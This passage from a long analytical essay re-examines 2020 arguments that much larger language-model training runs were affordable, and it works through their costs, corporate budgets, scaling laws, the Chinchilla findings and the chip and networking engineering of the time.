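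Jones's estimate of $10 million for labour was probably too high. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the development cost of the four models they examined, including GPT-3. If the hardware cost $4 million, staff would have cost roughly $2 million to $4 million.

### Pricing the larger runs

Jones calculated a price per petaflop/s-day. A V100 that cost $10,000, ran at 30 teraflop/s and was written off after a year would do about 11 petaflop/s-days of work, at about $900 each, which Jones rounded to $1,000. For a lower limit, Jones used the RTX 2080 Ti, a $1,000 gaming graphics card rated at 125 teraflop/s. Written off over a year, it would do a petaflop/s-day of work for $22, which Jones rounded to $25.

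These two prices are not comparable, because the V100's assumes a speed close to what OpenAI achieved, while the gaming card's assumes its theoretical peak. If the card also reached only a fifth of its peak, the price would be about $110. Even that is optimistic. By Li's calculation, GPT-3's parameters alone fill 700 gigabytes at full precision, so they must be split across many chips that constantly exchange data, which gaming cards are not built to do. Jones doubted the card could be used so efficiently, remarking that if such efficiency were achievable, "GPT-3 would've happened much sooner", but kept $25 as a lower bound.

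GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute cost $3.6 million at Jones's higher price and $91,000 at the lower one. A run 100 times larger would cost $364 million or $9 million, and a run 1,000 times larger would cost $3.6 billion or $91 million.

Jones, however, put the 1,000-fold run at $1 billion, which would be right only if computing cost about $275 per petaflop/s-day instead of $1,000. A simpler explanation is that Jones in effect rounded GPT-3 down from 3,640 petaflop/s-days to 1,000. In the post, Jones equated a 1,000-fold run with one "ZFLOPS-day", which is a million petaflop/s-days and costs $1 billion at $1,000 each. But 1,000 times GPT-3 is 3.64 million petaflop/s-days, so $1 billion would have bought a run only about 275 times GPT-3's size.

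The table multiplies each estimate by 100 and by 1,000. It compares the results with $50 billion, roughly what Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and capital expenditure in 2020.

| Basis of the estimate | GPT-3 | 100-fold run | Share of $50bn | 1,000-fold run | Share of $50bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming cards at peak speed, $25 per petaflop/s-day | $0.09m | $9m | 0.02% | $91m | 0.2% |
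| V100s, $1,000 per petaflop/s-day | $3.6m | $364m | 0.7% | $3.6bn | 7% |
| Lambda's rental price | $4.6m | $460m | 0.9% | $4.6bn | 9% |
| Cottier's 2022 final-run cost | $12m | $1.2bn | 2.4% | $12bn | 24% |
| Cottier's 2022 cost of all compute | $49m | $4.9bn | 10% | $49bn | 98% |

The last row is probably too high for the larger runs because it also multiplies the cost of experiments by 100 or 1,000. The small test models and the payroll don't have to grow in proportion to the final model. However, one failed full-size run would double the cost.

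Prices were also falling. Nvidia released the A100, the V100's successor, in May 2020. According to Cottier and colleagues, it cost $15,000 and had two and a half times the V100's peak speed, so each unit of speed cost about half as much. A company that took Jones's advice in July 2020 would have ordered A100s and, at the same utilisation, could have expected to pay perhaps half the V100 price in the table.

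### Buying the machine

All these figures are for using chips. Cottier and colleagues found that buying them typically costs 10 to 100 times as much up front. They multiply the price of a V100 by 1.69 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network, which comes to nearly $24,000 per chip. At that price, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have cost about $240 million, although OpenAI needed it for only 15 days.

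At the speed OpenAI achieved, a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would have needed about 40,500 V100s for a year. Buying them on the same terms would have cost a little under $1 billion, close to what Jones had in mind for a run of this size. The company would also have kept the chips afterwards. A run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's would have cost nearly $10 billion, assuming anyone could have supplied 405,000 chips.

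Google, the company Jones and Gwern most often had in mind, could probably have done the larger run for less than either the rental prices or the V100 prices imply, because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. Cottier and colleagues estimated that each TPU cost Google around $5,000. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured the third generation at about 46 teraflop/s while training T5, almost twice what OpenAI got from a V100. At that speed, a 100-fold run needs about 22,000 TPUs for a year. With servers and networking, they would have cost Google roughly $230 million. Google does not sell TPUs, however, and the estimate of their cost could be off by a factor of four or five.

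### The budgets of 2020

Jones's estimate that Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent $40 billion a year, half of it capital expenditure, was too low for Google. Alphabet (2021) reported research spending of $26.0 billion in 2019, the last full year before Jones's post, and $27.6 billion in 2020. Capital expenditure was $23.5 billion in 2019 and $22.3 billion in 2020. The total each year was about $50 billion, a quarter more than Jones's estimate.

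Amazon is harder to compare. Amazon (2020) reported that its operations brought in $38.5 billion in cash in 2019, of which $25.8 billion was left after purchases of property and equipment. The difference, $12.7 billion, is its net capital expenditure, well short of Jones's $20 billion. But Amazon also acquired equipment on long leases and spent another $9.6 billion repaying them. If those repayments count, Jones was about right. Amazon (2022) gave cash flows for 2020 that imply net capital expenditure of $35 billion, excluding the leases. Some of this money went into warehouses rather than computing.

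Jones compared GPT-3's cost with the three companies' combined budgets, which makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because each company would have had to pay for its own run. A run 100 times larger would have cost between 0.7 and 2.4 per cent of Alphabet's $50 billion budget, based on the three middle rows of the table. For a company with half that budget, the share would have been twice as large, but still under 5 per cent.

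Much of Alphabet's research budget, however, was already committed to salaries, and its capital expenditure paid for data centres that Search and YouTube needed, so the money left after these expenses is a better guide to what it could afford. In 2019 Alphabet had $31 billion left, and it spent $18 billion on buying back its own shares. In 2020 it spent $31 billion on buybacks and still finished the year with $137 billion in cash and securities. At Lambda's price, a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would have cost 1.5 per cent of what was left in 2019, and even at $4.9 billion it would have cost 16 per cent.

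Alphabet was also used to losing money on speculative projects. Its "Other Bets", a group of ventures outside Google's main business, made an operating loss of $4.8 billion in 2019 and $4.5 billion in 2020. The same money would have paid for a training run 1,000 times larger than GPT-3's at Lambda's price, or one 100 times larger at Cottier's much higher estimate for all compute.

### If GPT-3 cost ten times as much

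If Lambda's estimate was too low by a factor of ten, GPT-3 cost $46 million, and a run 100 times larger would have cost $4.6 billion. This is realistic, since $46 million is close to Cottier's $49 million. Alphabet could still have paid for the larger run out of one year's spare cash, but executives would have had to argue about it. Jones would still be right that the money was available, but the cost of the next step would no longer be "insignificant".

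The claim about a 1,000-fold run is much weaker. Such a run would have cost $46 billion, nearly as much as Alphabet spent on research and capital expenditure combined in a year. Alphabet had enough cash, but no board would have approved spending that much on an experiment.

A 100-fold run would have used up all of the $31 billion that Alphabet had left in 2019 only if GPT-3 had cost $310 million, which is 67 times Lambda's estimate and more than twice the top of Cottier's widest interval. A 1,000-fold run would have used it up if GPT-3 had cost $31 million, which is less than seven times Lambda's estimate and well inside that interval. The case for a 100-fold run therefore doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of GPT-3's cost, but the case for a 1,000-fold run requires a more precise estimate than anyone outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have made in 2020.

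### What the prices leave out

Cottier and colleagues did not count the cost of data-centre buildings or of acquiring training text, and a run 100 times larger would have needed more of both. Including these costs might raise the total by a large fraction, but probably not tenfold.

The cost of diverting chips and people from other work is harder to estimate. If Google had idle TPUs, using them for a language model would have cost little more than the electricity. If cloud customers were waiting to rent them, the cost was the rent Google gave up, and the rental price that Epoch AI treats as an upper bound is the right estimate. If Google needed the chips to improve Search, the cost could have been higher than any rental price. Patterson and colleagues point out that Google trains large models on dedicated machines, so training doesn't slow down the ordinary processors that run its services.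 But it competes with other AI projects for TPUs. The largest Google runs they examined used 1,024 TPUs for about a month, and a run 100 times larger than GPT-3's would have occupied more than 20 times as many for a year.

The same is true of staff. Cottier and colleagues put the typical pay of an AI researcher or engineer at about $330,000 a year, including shares, so a team of 100 would cost $33 million. That is small beside the price of the chips. But Google's main business took in $169 billion in 2020, and if the same 100 people could have raised this by 1 per cent, taking them off that work would have cost $1.7 billion a year in revenue. Few people anywhere had trained a model on thousands of chips, and an executive who moved them to a giant language model had to take them off something else. Estimates based on chip prices leave out the value of that other work, which outsiders could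 not have worked out from the companies' accounts.

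## Scaling experiments: what more money could be expected to buy

Chip prices give the cost of a larger run, but Google also needed a reason to think the model would be better. In 2020 the best evidence came from OpenAI, whose researchers had trained many small language models and found that errors shrank in a very regular way as model size increased. They also warned that the pattern might end at roughly GPT-3's size.

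### The curves of 2020

Researchers measure a language model's errors by its loss. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If the actual next token had probability p, the loss on it is −ln p, and researchers average this over a large amount of text. A loss of 1.73 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. No model can reach zero, because nobody's writing is completely predictable.

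Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the models' size, shape, training text and training time. The loss depended strongly on size, text and compute, and very little on shape. It followed a power law in each of the first three, meaning that multiplying one of them by a fixed factor always changed the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5 per cent, provided there was enough text. Using ten times the compute, allocated in the best way, lowered it by about 11 per cent. The models improved in parallel on books and Wikipedia, which they had not trained on, so the gains were not limited to the kind of pages Reddit users link to.

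The study also gave a rule for spending a larger budget. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", because the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73, where C is training compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore make the model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

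Brown and colleagues tested the curve well beyond its original range by training eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They found "only a slight (if any) departure" from the power law over another two orders of magnitude of compute. They also answered critics who had concluded that scaling was "not the path forward" because doubling the size of the best models had recently gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. GPT-3 gained eight points on it with no examples in its prompt.

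Gwern had partly agreed with the critics. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* he admitted that several models from 2019 and early 2020 had made him think the scaling curves were starting to bend, and that further scaling might be hard to justify by 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 was well past that size and still followed the scaling trend.

### Extrapolating to a 1,000-fold run

To estimate the loss of a larger model, Gwern used the curve from the GPT-3 paper:

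loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048), with C in petaflop/s-days

For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, this gives a loss of 1.73. A 100-fold run would reach 1.39 and a 1,000-fold run 1.24, which is like choosing among three or four equally likely tokens. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about a tenth, and halving it takes nearly two million times the compute.

Gwern compared this with the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He put GPT-2's loss at 3.3, which meant that GPT-3 had roughly halved it, and asked what a further 30 per cent reduction might bring. But the 3.3 is in bits, which use logarithms to base 2, while GPT-3's 1.73 uses natural logarithms. In the same units as GPT-3's, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so GPT-3 had lowered it by only a quarter. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different test texts, but correcting the units helps Gwern's case. His figures implied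 that the step from GPT-3 to a 1,000-fold model would be much smaller than the previous one, which had already impressed people, but it would have been slightly larger.

### What a lower loss would buy

A loss of 1.24 had no commercial value in itself. A company needed to know what the model would be able to do, and it could not work that out from the curves. When Gwern asked himself which abilities the next drop in loss would bring, he wrote "I don't know" and added that he knew of nobody else who did.

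The loss is an average, so important abilities can count for very little in it. Gwern gave the example of a model that guesses at random whether a woman in a story is "he" or "she". Learning to get this right every time would lower its loss by less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistakes immediately. Kaplan and colleagues compared the problem to economic growth, which looks smooth in total and doesn't show which inventions produced it.

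*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, a forum post, plotted the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions and extended the trends to larger models. Most scores rose smoothly as the loss fell, but arithmetic scores did not. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) later examined 36 models of different sizes and also found a link between compute and average scores. These averages followed an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. But it is hard to predict where the steep part will begin from scores at the bottom of the curve.

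MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, shows how hard it was at the time to judge the gains from scaling. Guessing scores 25 per cent. GPT-2 scored 32.4 and GPT-3 43.9, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, and GPT-4 later scored 86.4. In 2021, a group of 73 experienced forecasters predicted that the best score would be 57.1 per cent in June 2022 and 63.4 per cent in June 2023. They knew about GPT-3 and the scaling laws, but a DeepMind model had reached 67.6 by March 2022, more than a year before they expected a score that high.

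Measurements supported the claim that a larger model would predict text better, but the claim that it would be worth a billion dollars was a judgement. The judgement was reasonable, because earlier drops in loss had brought useful abilities. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes GPT-3's text as "qualitatively superior" to GPT-2's, with signs of concepts that the smaller model had not learned. But nobody could have told an executive definitively which products a run 100 times larger would make possible.

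### The predicted breakdown

A more technical objection came from the scaling research. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that two of their formulas could not both hold indefinitely. If a developer followed their spending rule, the loss should fall as C^(−0.05). But the rule adds text so slowly that, by their formula for text, the loss could fall no faster than about C^(−0.03). At some point the first formula predicts a lower loss than the second allows.

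They calculated that the two curves cross at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, with a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of about 1.7. GPT-3 had already used more than a third of that compute, and its estimated loss was 1.73. They conjectured that the crossing point might be where a model had learned everything it could reliably learn from text, in which case the loss would stop falling there or earlier. If so, a 100-fold increase in compute would barely lower the loss.

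Jones listed this in *Are we in an AI overhang?* as the first obstacle other than money. Jones suggested that models able to read longer passages might get further, but added, "More likely I'm misunderstanding something." A commenter argued that GPT-3 was already near the limit and that the constraint was now text rather than compute. Jones found it strange that hardly anyone else had raised the point.

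Gwern replied that the location of the crossing was very uncertain, anywhere from 10,000 to a million petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was still exactly on the old curve, which suggested a later crossing. It also processed passages twice as long as those used in the earlier study, which had probably moved that point later still. He thought the crossing might lie beyond the 100-fold to 1,000-fold range people were discussing.

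His own numbers only partly support this. A 100-fold run would use 364,000 petaflop/s-days, which is within his range, but a 1,000-fold run would use 3.6 million, which is above it. Kaplan and colleagues said their estimate of the crossing point could be off by a factor of ten either way, so even a 100-fold run would have passed the latest point they allowed for.

Gwern's better point in the same comment was that the crossing might only lead to a slower curve that needed more text. If the loss had followed the old curve up to 10,000 petaflop/s-days and the slower one from there, a 100-fold run would have reached about 1.48 instead of 1.39, and a 1,000-fold run about 1.38 instead of 1.24. The 1,000-fold run would then have done roughly as well as a 100-fold run was expected to do. That would have been a poor return on several billion dollars, though the model would still have been better than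 GPT-3. In 2020 nobody could rule out this outcome or the worse one, in which the loss stopped falling altogether.

### Chinchilla

The contradiction came largely from the spending rule. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best use of a budget in three ways, and each time found that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate, both roughly as C^0.5, so a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double the text.

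DeepMind's researchers traced much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Engineers lower it gradually so that a model makes fine adjustments near the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model and used the loss partway through to estimate how a model would do with less text. A model halfway through a long schedule has not yet made its fine adjustments, so it looks worse than one whose schedule was planned for the shorter run. Most of the models Kaplan and colleagues trained were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

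DeepMind tested the new rule against Gopher, a model it had already built, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same compute, the researchers trained Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters, on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, against 60.0 for Gopher, and was cheaper to run because it was smaller. It also beat a model with 530 billion parameters on nearly every test they shared. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that they had only one comparison at full scale and no tests at intermediate sizes.

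The new rule removes most of the contradiction. If text grows as C^0.5, then under the formula for text the loss can fall as C^(−0.0475), almost the same rate as in the curve Gwern extended. Anyone who supplied enough text could therefore expect the loss to keep falling at about that rate well past 10,000 petaflop/s-days.

Chinchilla did not show that the loss could fall without limit. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula with a floor:

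loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is, and the other two terms are the loss added by too small a model and too little text. The formula gives GPT-3 a loss of 2.00, of which 0.31 was avoidable. These figures are not comparable with Gwern's, because the text and tokens were different. A well-designed run with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would reach 1.79. That is only 11 per cent lower in total, but it removes about two thirds of the avoidable part. Kaplan and colleagues had suggested that the avoidable part might be a more meaningful measure than the total, and that even a small reduction in it could bring a large gain in ability.

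By this formula, GPT-3 looks badly designed, because most of its avoidable loss came from having too little text. Cottier calculated in 2022 that a developer could have reached the same loss with about a third of the compute by training a 15-billion-parameter model on 1.17 trillion tokens.

### How much text a larger run needed

A common rule of thumb drawn from Chinchilla, 20 tokens per parameter, implies that a 1,000-fold run would need roughly 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens. Jones's estimate of 10 trillion tokens was only a third of that, but the 2020 spending rule implies even fewer, about 2 trillion. Jones's square-root assumption probably came from a second, faster-growing rule (C^0.54) that Kaplan and colleagues gave for how much text it takes to stop a model from memorising its training data. The assumption was almost the same as Chinchilla's rule, but the estimate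 was too low because it started from GPT-3, which was trained on too little text.

Jones thought text would be easy to find, since the world's 130 million books contained more than 10 trillion words. At about 1.4 tokens per word, the ratio in OpenAI's web text, those books would supply some 14 trillion tokens. That was less than half of what a 1,000-fold run needed, even if a company could digitise every book and get permission to use it. The web had more text, but of lower quality. Brown and colleagues filtered 45 terabytes of web text down to 570 gigabytes, or 410 billion tokens. With books, Wikipedia and other sources, OpenAI had about 500 billion tokens. A 100-fold run needed about 20 times as many, and a 1,000-fold run about 65 times. Collecting and cleaning that much text was possible in principle, but a large project that hardly anyone in 2020 thought necessary.

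### What a 100-fold run would have wasted

A company that took Jones's advice in July 2020 would have designed its model almost two years before Chinchilla. The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to compare four ways of spending 100 times GPT-3's compute. The last column gives the compute that a run with 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same loss.

| Design of the 100-fold run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Balanced run with the same loss |
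|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text as GPT-3, larger model | 17.5 trillion | 0.3 trillion | 1.95 | 1.2 × GPT-3 |
| Kaplan and colleagues' spending rule | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.89 | about 8 × GPT-3 |
| Jones's square-root assumption | 1.75 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.85 | about 34 × GPT-3 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 0.5 trillion | 10 trillion | 1.83 | 100 × GPT-3 |

A run designed by the published rule would have wasted about nine tenths of its compute. At Lambda's price, the company would have paid $460 million for a model it could have trained for about $40 million. The model would also have been ten times larger than necessary, making it more expensive to run each time anyone used it. The first row is even worse, and it was a real possibility, because most developers of large models over the next two years trained them on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

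These figures are rough, because the formula is based on models of up to 16 billion parameters and small changes in its exponents could easily double the 8 in the second row. The wasted compute also overstates what the company would have lost, since returns diminish so quickly. The second design still achieves about two thirds of the best design's improvement over GPT-3. Jones was right that money could buy a better model immediately, but most of it would have been wasted.

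Much of this waste was avoidable. In one of their three methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used no run larger than 3 × 10²¹ operations, about one per cent of GPT-3's compute. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars could have paid for such experiments first. But the experiments would have delayed the large run, and a company in a hurry to use the published rule had no obvious reason to doubt it.

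### Returns to scale in 2025 and 2026

The loss has kept falling since then. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies agree not to go below certain loss levels until they can monitor their models better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as saying the data would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) saw a "remarkable acceleration" in the curve over roughly the previous year. Nobody yet knows where the floor is, which Pachocki listed as a difficulty with his proposal.

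Jared Kaplan, who had co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at the AI company Anthropic, replied in December with Anthropic's own curve, which also falls. The 2020 conjecture allowed that the loss might stop falling at GPT-3's level, and these curves are good evidence that it did not. But they show the loss over time, which combines the effects of more compute, better text and better methods, so they do not show how much of the later improvement came from compute.

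They also cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a high score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent way to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it omits everything the second stage adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on his article, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with losses on a different scale from those of 2020.

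| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, so better pretraining still seems to have helped. But o1 had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored more than 15 points higher, and o3 did better again. The models differ in other ways too, and the figures do not include what each improvement cost. Even so, a company deciding how to use its next billion dollars of compute could no longer assume that a larger pretraining run was the best choice.

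Compute can also go into running the finished model. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose linearly with the logarithm of the compute it used to answer. These returns also diminish, because each equal gain requires multiplying the compute, but users can choose to pay for the extra compute only on questions that matter. Running costs have also changed how developers train models. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often train smaller models on far more text than that, which makes training less efficient but the model cheaper to use.

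Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). That is at most about 320 times GPT-3's compute, well within the range that Jones and Gwern were discussing, although Anthropic's largest models may have used more. Some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations were among the most capable in the world when they came out. With the methods of 2020, the same amount of compute would have produced a much weaker model.

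## Engineering reports: whether so large a run could have been carried out in 2020

A company that wanted a 100-fold run in July 2020 would have needed to obtain tens of thousands of chips and make them work as a single machine for months. In *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Jones wrote that networking 500 V100s was one challenge and networking 500,000 "another entirely". Engineers have since published reports on large training runs that show roughly how hard such a run would have been.

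### How many chips

A V100 running at 30 teraflop/s, the speed Jones assumed, does about 9.5 × 10²⁰ operations in a year, so a 100-fold run would need 33,000 chip-years, or 100,000 V100s running for four months. An A100 running at 125 teraflop/s, 40 per cent of its peak speed of 312, would reduce this to 8,000 chip-years, or 24,000 chips for four months.

The table adds Google's TPUs, at the speeds Google reached while training T5 and PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

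| Chip and year of introduction | Speed in training (teraflop/s) | Chip-years for a 100-fold run | Chips to finish in four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, 2017 | 30 | 33,000 | 100,000 |
| Nvidia A100, 2020 | 125 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Google TPU v3, 2018 | 46 | 22,000 | 65,000 |
| Google TPU v4, 2020 | 159 | 6,300 | 19,000 |

In *AI and Compute*, a policy paper from Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) similarly estimated that a model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would need 7,600 chips for a year. They assumed about a quarter more computing than a 100-fold run, but also faster chips.

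Jones's comparison of 500 chips with 500,000 makes the task look harder than it was. The figure of 500 is for a run lasting a year, but OpenAI had used 10,000 V100s for about two weeks. Scaling that up to 24,000 A100s for four months means connecting only 2.4 times as many chips. The rest of the 100-fold increase comes from running eight times as long on chips that are five times as fast. OpenAI could have trained a model with eight times GPT-3's compute on the machine it already had by running it for four months.

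### What Nvidia could supply

GPT-3's $5 million worth of V100s was 0.4 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, less than half the one per cent that Jones had estimated. Nvidia (2020) reported data-centre revenue of $1.14 billion for the three months to 26 April and $1.75 billion for the next three. The second figure included sales by Mellanox, a networking-equipment maker that Nvidia had just bought. Mellanox brought in 14 per cent of the whole company's revenue, or about $540 million. If all of that counted as data-centre revenue, data-centre chips brought in about $1.2 billion, and GPT-3's share was 0.4 per cent in that quarter too.

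One company could probably have bought enough chips. At $15,000 each, 24,000 A100s would have cost $360 million, or 30 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre chip revenue for one quarter. The V100 would have been a worse choice, because 100,000 of them at $10,000 each would have cost $1 billion, or more than 80 per cent of that revenue.

Jones worried more about several companies scaling up at once, and Nvidia's revenue supports that concern. Three simultaneous 100-fold runs would have needed A100s worth about 90 per cent of a quarter's revenue. The strain on supply would have been even greater than this suggests, because Nvidia had only just introduced the A100 and still earned much of its revenue from other chips. According to CRN's *Nvidia Data Center Sales Soar As Hyperscalers Adopt A100 GPU*, the largest cloud companies were already buying the A100 that spring. These were mostly the companies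 Jones had in mind, so they could have used some of those chips themselves instead of renting them to cloud customers. Otherwise they would have had to outbid each other or wait. Lohn and Musser noted that by January 2022 excess demand had pushed graphics chips to two or three times their retail price.

Lohn and Musser thought the supply of chips was ample for a run of this size because they estimated that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. That figure is far too high for chips suited to training. They assumed that data centres accounted for the same share of Nvidia's chip shipments as of its revenue, but data-centre chips cost much more than gaming cards. Nvidia's data-centre revenue in mid-2020 was equivalent to sales of about 100,000 chips a quarter at $10,000 to $15,000 each.

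### Google's own chips

Google could avoid the queue by using its TPUs, but in 2020 it did not have a machine big enough. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the third generation of TPU came in machines of up to 1,024 chips. The fourth, which Google began deploying in 2020, had more than twice the peak speed and came in machines of up to 4,096 chips. At the speed Google reached with T5, a full-size third-generation machine would have taken 21 years to complete a 100-fold run. A full-size fourth-generation machine would still have needed at least 18 months.

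Google's researchers did not yet have the software needed to use several of these machines, which Google calls pods, together. Fast dedicated links connect the chips inside a pod, but only the ordinary data-centre network connects one pod to another. As late as March 2022, *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) reported that JAX, a programming system for training neural networks, "cannot scale beyond a single TPU pod". The researchers had built the Pathways system to remove that limit, and found that it could train a model across two groups of chips with little loss of speed.

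Jouppi and colleagues contradict Gwern's claim that Google already had the hardware, at least for its third-generation chips. They explain that Google had too few of these chips to train large language models in a reasonable time, and that the fixed wiring between them made it hard to divide a model efficiently. They were writing in 2023, but about the chips Google had most of in 2020.

Google's fourth-generation machine suited language models much better, though this was partly luck, since Google had started designing it two years before the GPT-3 paper. A new machine of this kind takes two years or more to design, build and deploy, so an executive convinced by GPT-3 could have ordered more of these machines but could not have got a better one any sooner. Five full machines could have completed a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's in about four months. Google had deployed dozens by 2023 but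 has not disclosed how many it had in 2020.

PaLM is the best-documented example of what Google could do once the hardware and software were ready. It had 540 billion parameters, and Google trained it with about eight times GPT-3's compute. Jouppi and colleagues report that PaLM sustained 57.8 per cent of the chips' peak speed over 50 days, compared with the 20 per cent that OpenAI had managed with GPT-3. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), a paper that used the model, describes the hardware as two pods with 3,072 chips. This must mean 3,072 in each pod, because 3,072 in total could not have finished the training in 50 days. The combined 6,144 chips were only about a third of the number needed for a 100-fold run in four months.

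GPT-4 would be a closer comparison, but OpenAI has not published what hardware it used, and outside accounts rest on unconfirmed reports.

### How to split a model across thousands of chips

A chip works quickly only on numbers in its own memory, and the largest A100s hold 80 gigabytes. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up 2,000 gigabytes, and training needs several times more space for the corrections and other intermediate results. Engineers must therefore divide both the model and the work among chips, which they do in three ways.

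In data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes different passages of text. The chips then average their corrections to keep the copies identical. This method is simple, but a large model does not fit on one chip, and the number of copies can't exceed the number of passages in a batch, which is the text the model processes before each correction.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the network across several chips. A layer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so each chip can take a strip of a table and compute part of the result. The chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer, so this works well only inside one server, where typically eight chips share very fast links.

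Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different servers, and text passes from one to the next as on an assembly line. The last servers have nothing to do until the first passages reach them, and the first servers then wait while the last ones finish. If there are p stages and the batch is split into m pieces, then

idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ m

Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, showed how to combine all three, using tensor parallelism within each server, pipelines between servers, and data parallelism to run several copies of the whole arrangement. They tested a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s and reached 163 teraflop/s per chip, 52 per cent of peak. About a quarter of this computation repeated earlier calculations to save memory, which left 122 teraflop/s of useful work,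 close to the 125 assumed above. They estimated that training would take 34 days for GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s and 84 days for the trillion-parameter model on all 3,072.

Narayanan and colleagues also showed how easily money could be wasted without such methods. A poor combination of tensor and pipeline parallelism could halve the training speed. They compared their system with ZeRO-3, another way of spreading a model over many chips, which they ran without dividing up the layers. With a fixed batch size, training a model of GPT-3's size with ZeRO-3 would have taken 74 days on either 768 or 1,536 chips. Doubling the chips would have cut their own system's time from 43 days to 23.

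They published this in April 2021, nine months after Jones's post, and released the software for anyone to use. A company that started earlier would have had to develop something similar or accept a slower run. At OpenAI's 20 per cent utilisation, a 100-fold run in four months would have needed 48,000 A100s instead of 24,000.

Going from 3,072 chips to 24,000 would have raised new problems. In the trillion-parameter test, each copy of the model occupied 512 chips in 64 stages, and six copies split a batch of 3,072 passages, so each copy processed 512 passages. If passages entered the stages one at a time, the chips' idle time was about 12 per cent of their working time. With the same batch spread over 24,000 chips, there would have been about 47 copies with only 65 passages each, and the chips would have been idle for almost as long as they worked. Narayanan and colleagues' refined schedule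 could have roughly halved the idle time. Engineers could also have enlarged the batch, but beyond a certain size this does little to speed up learning. They could probably have solved these problems, but only by experimenting on a very large machine.

Whether the run was feasible also depended on the size of the model. Narayanan and colleagues tested models with up to 1 trillion parameters. A Chinchilla-style design, with half a trillion, fell within that range, but a model built under the 2020 spending rule would have had 5 trillion, five times as many as their largest.

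In 2022 some experts doubted that engineers could spread models like GPT-3 over many more chips. Lohn and Musser called the resulting traffic between chips "arguably the main impediment" to larger models, but it turned out not to be a fundamental limit. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports training trillion-parameter models at more than 10 exaflop/s (10¹⁹ operations a second). That is about 20 times the total speed Narayanan and colleagues reached, though much faster chips account for part of the gain.

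### Keeping the machine running

During training, the chips exchange results at every step, so one broken server can stop all the others. If each server works 99.9 per cent of the time, all the servers in a cluster of 1,000 are working at once only 37 per cent of the time. For a cluster of 24,000 A100s, which has 3,000 servers, the figure is 5 per cent. Operators therefore need spare servers, and the software has to save regular copies of the model, called checkpoints, so that a run can resume from the latest one.

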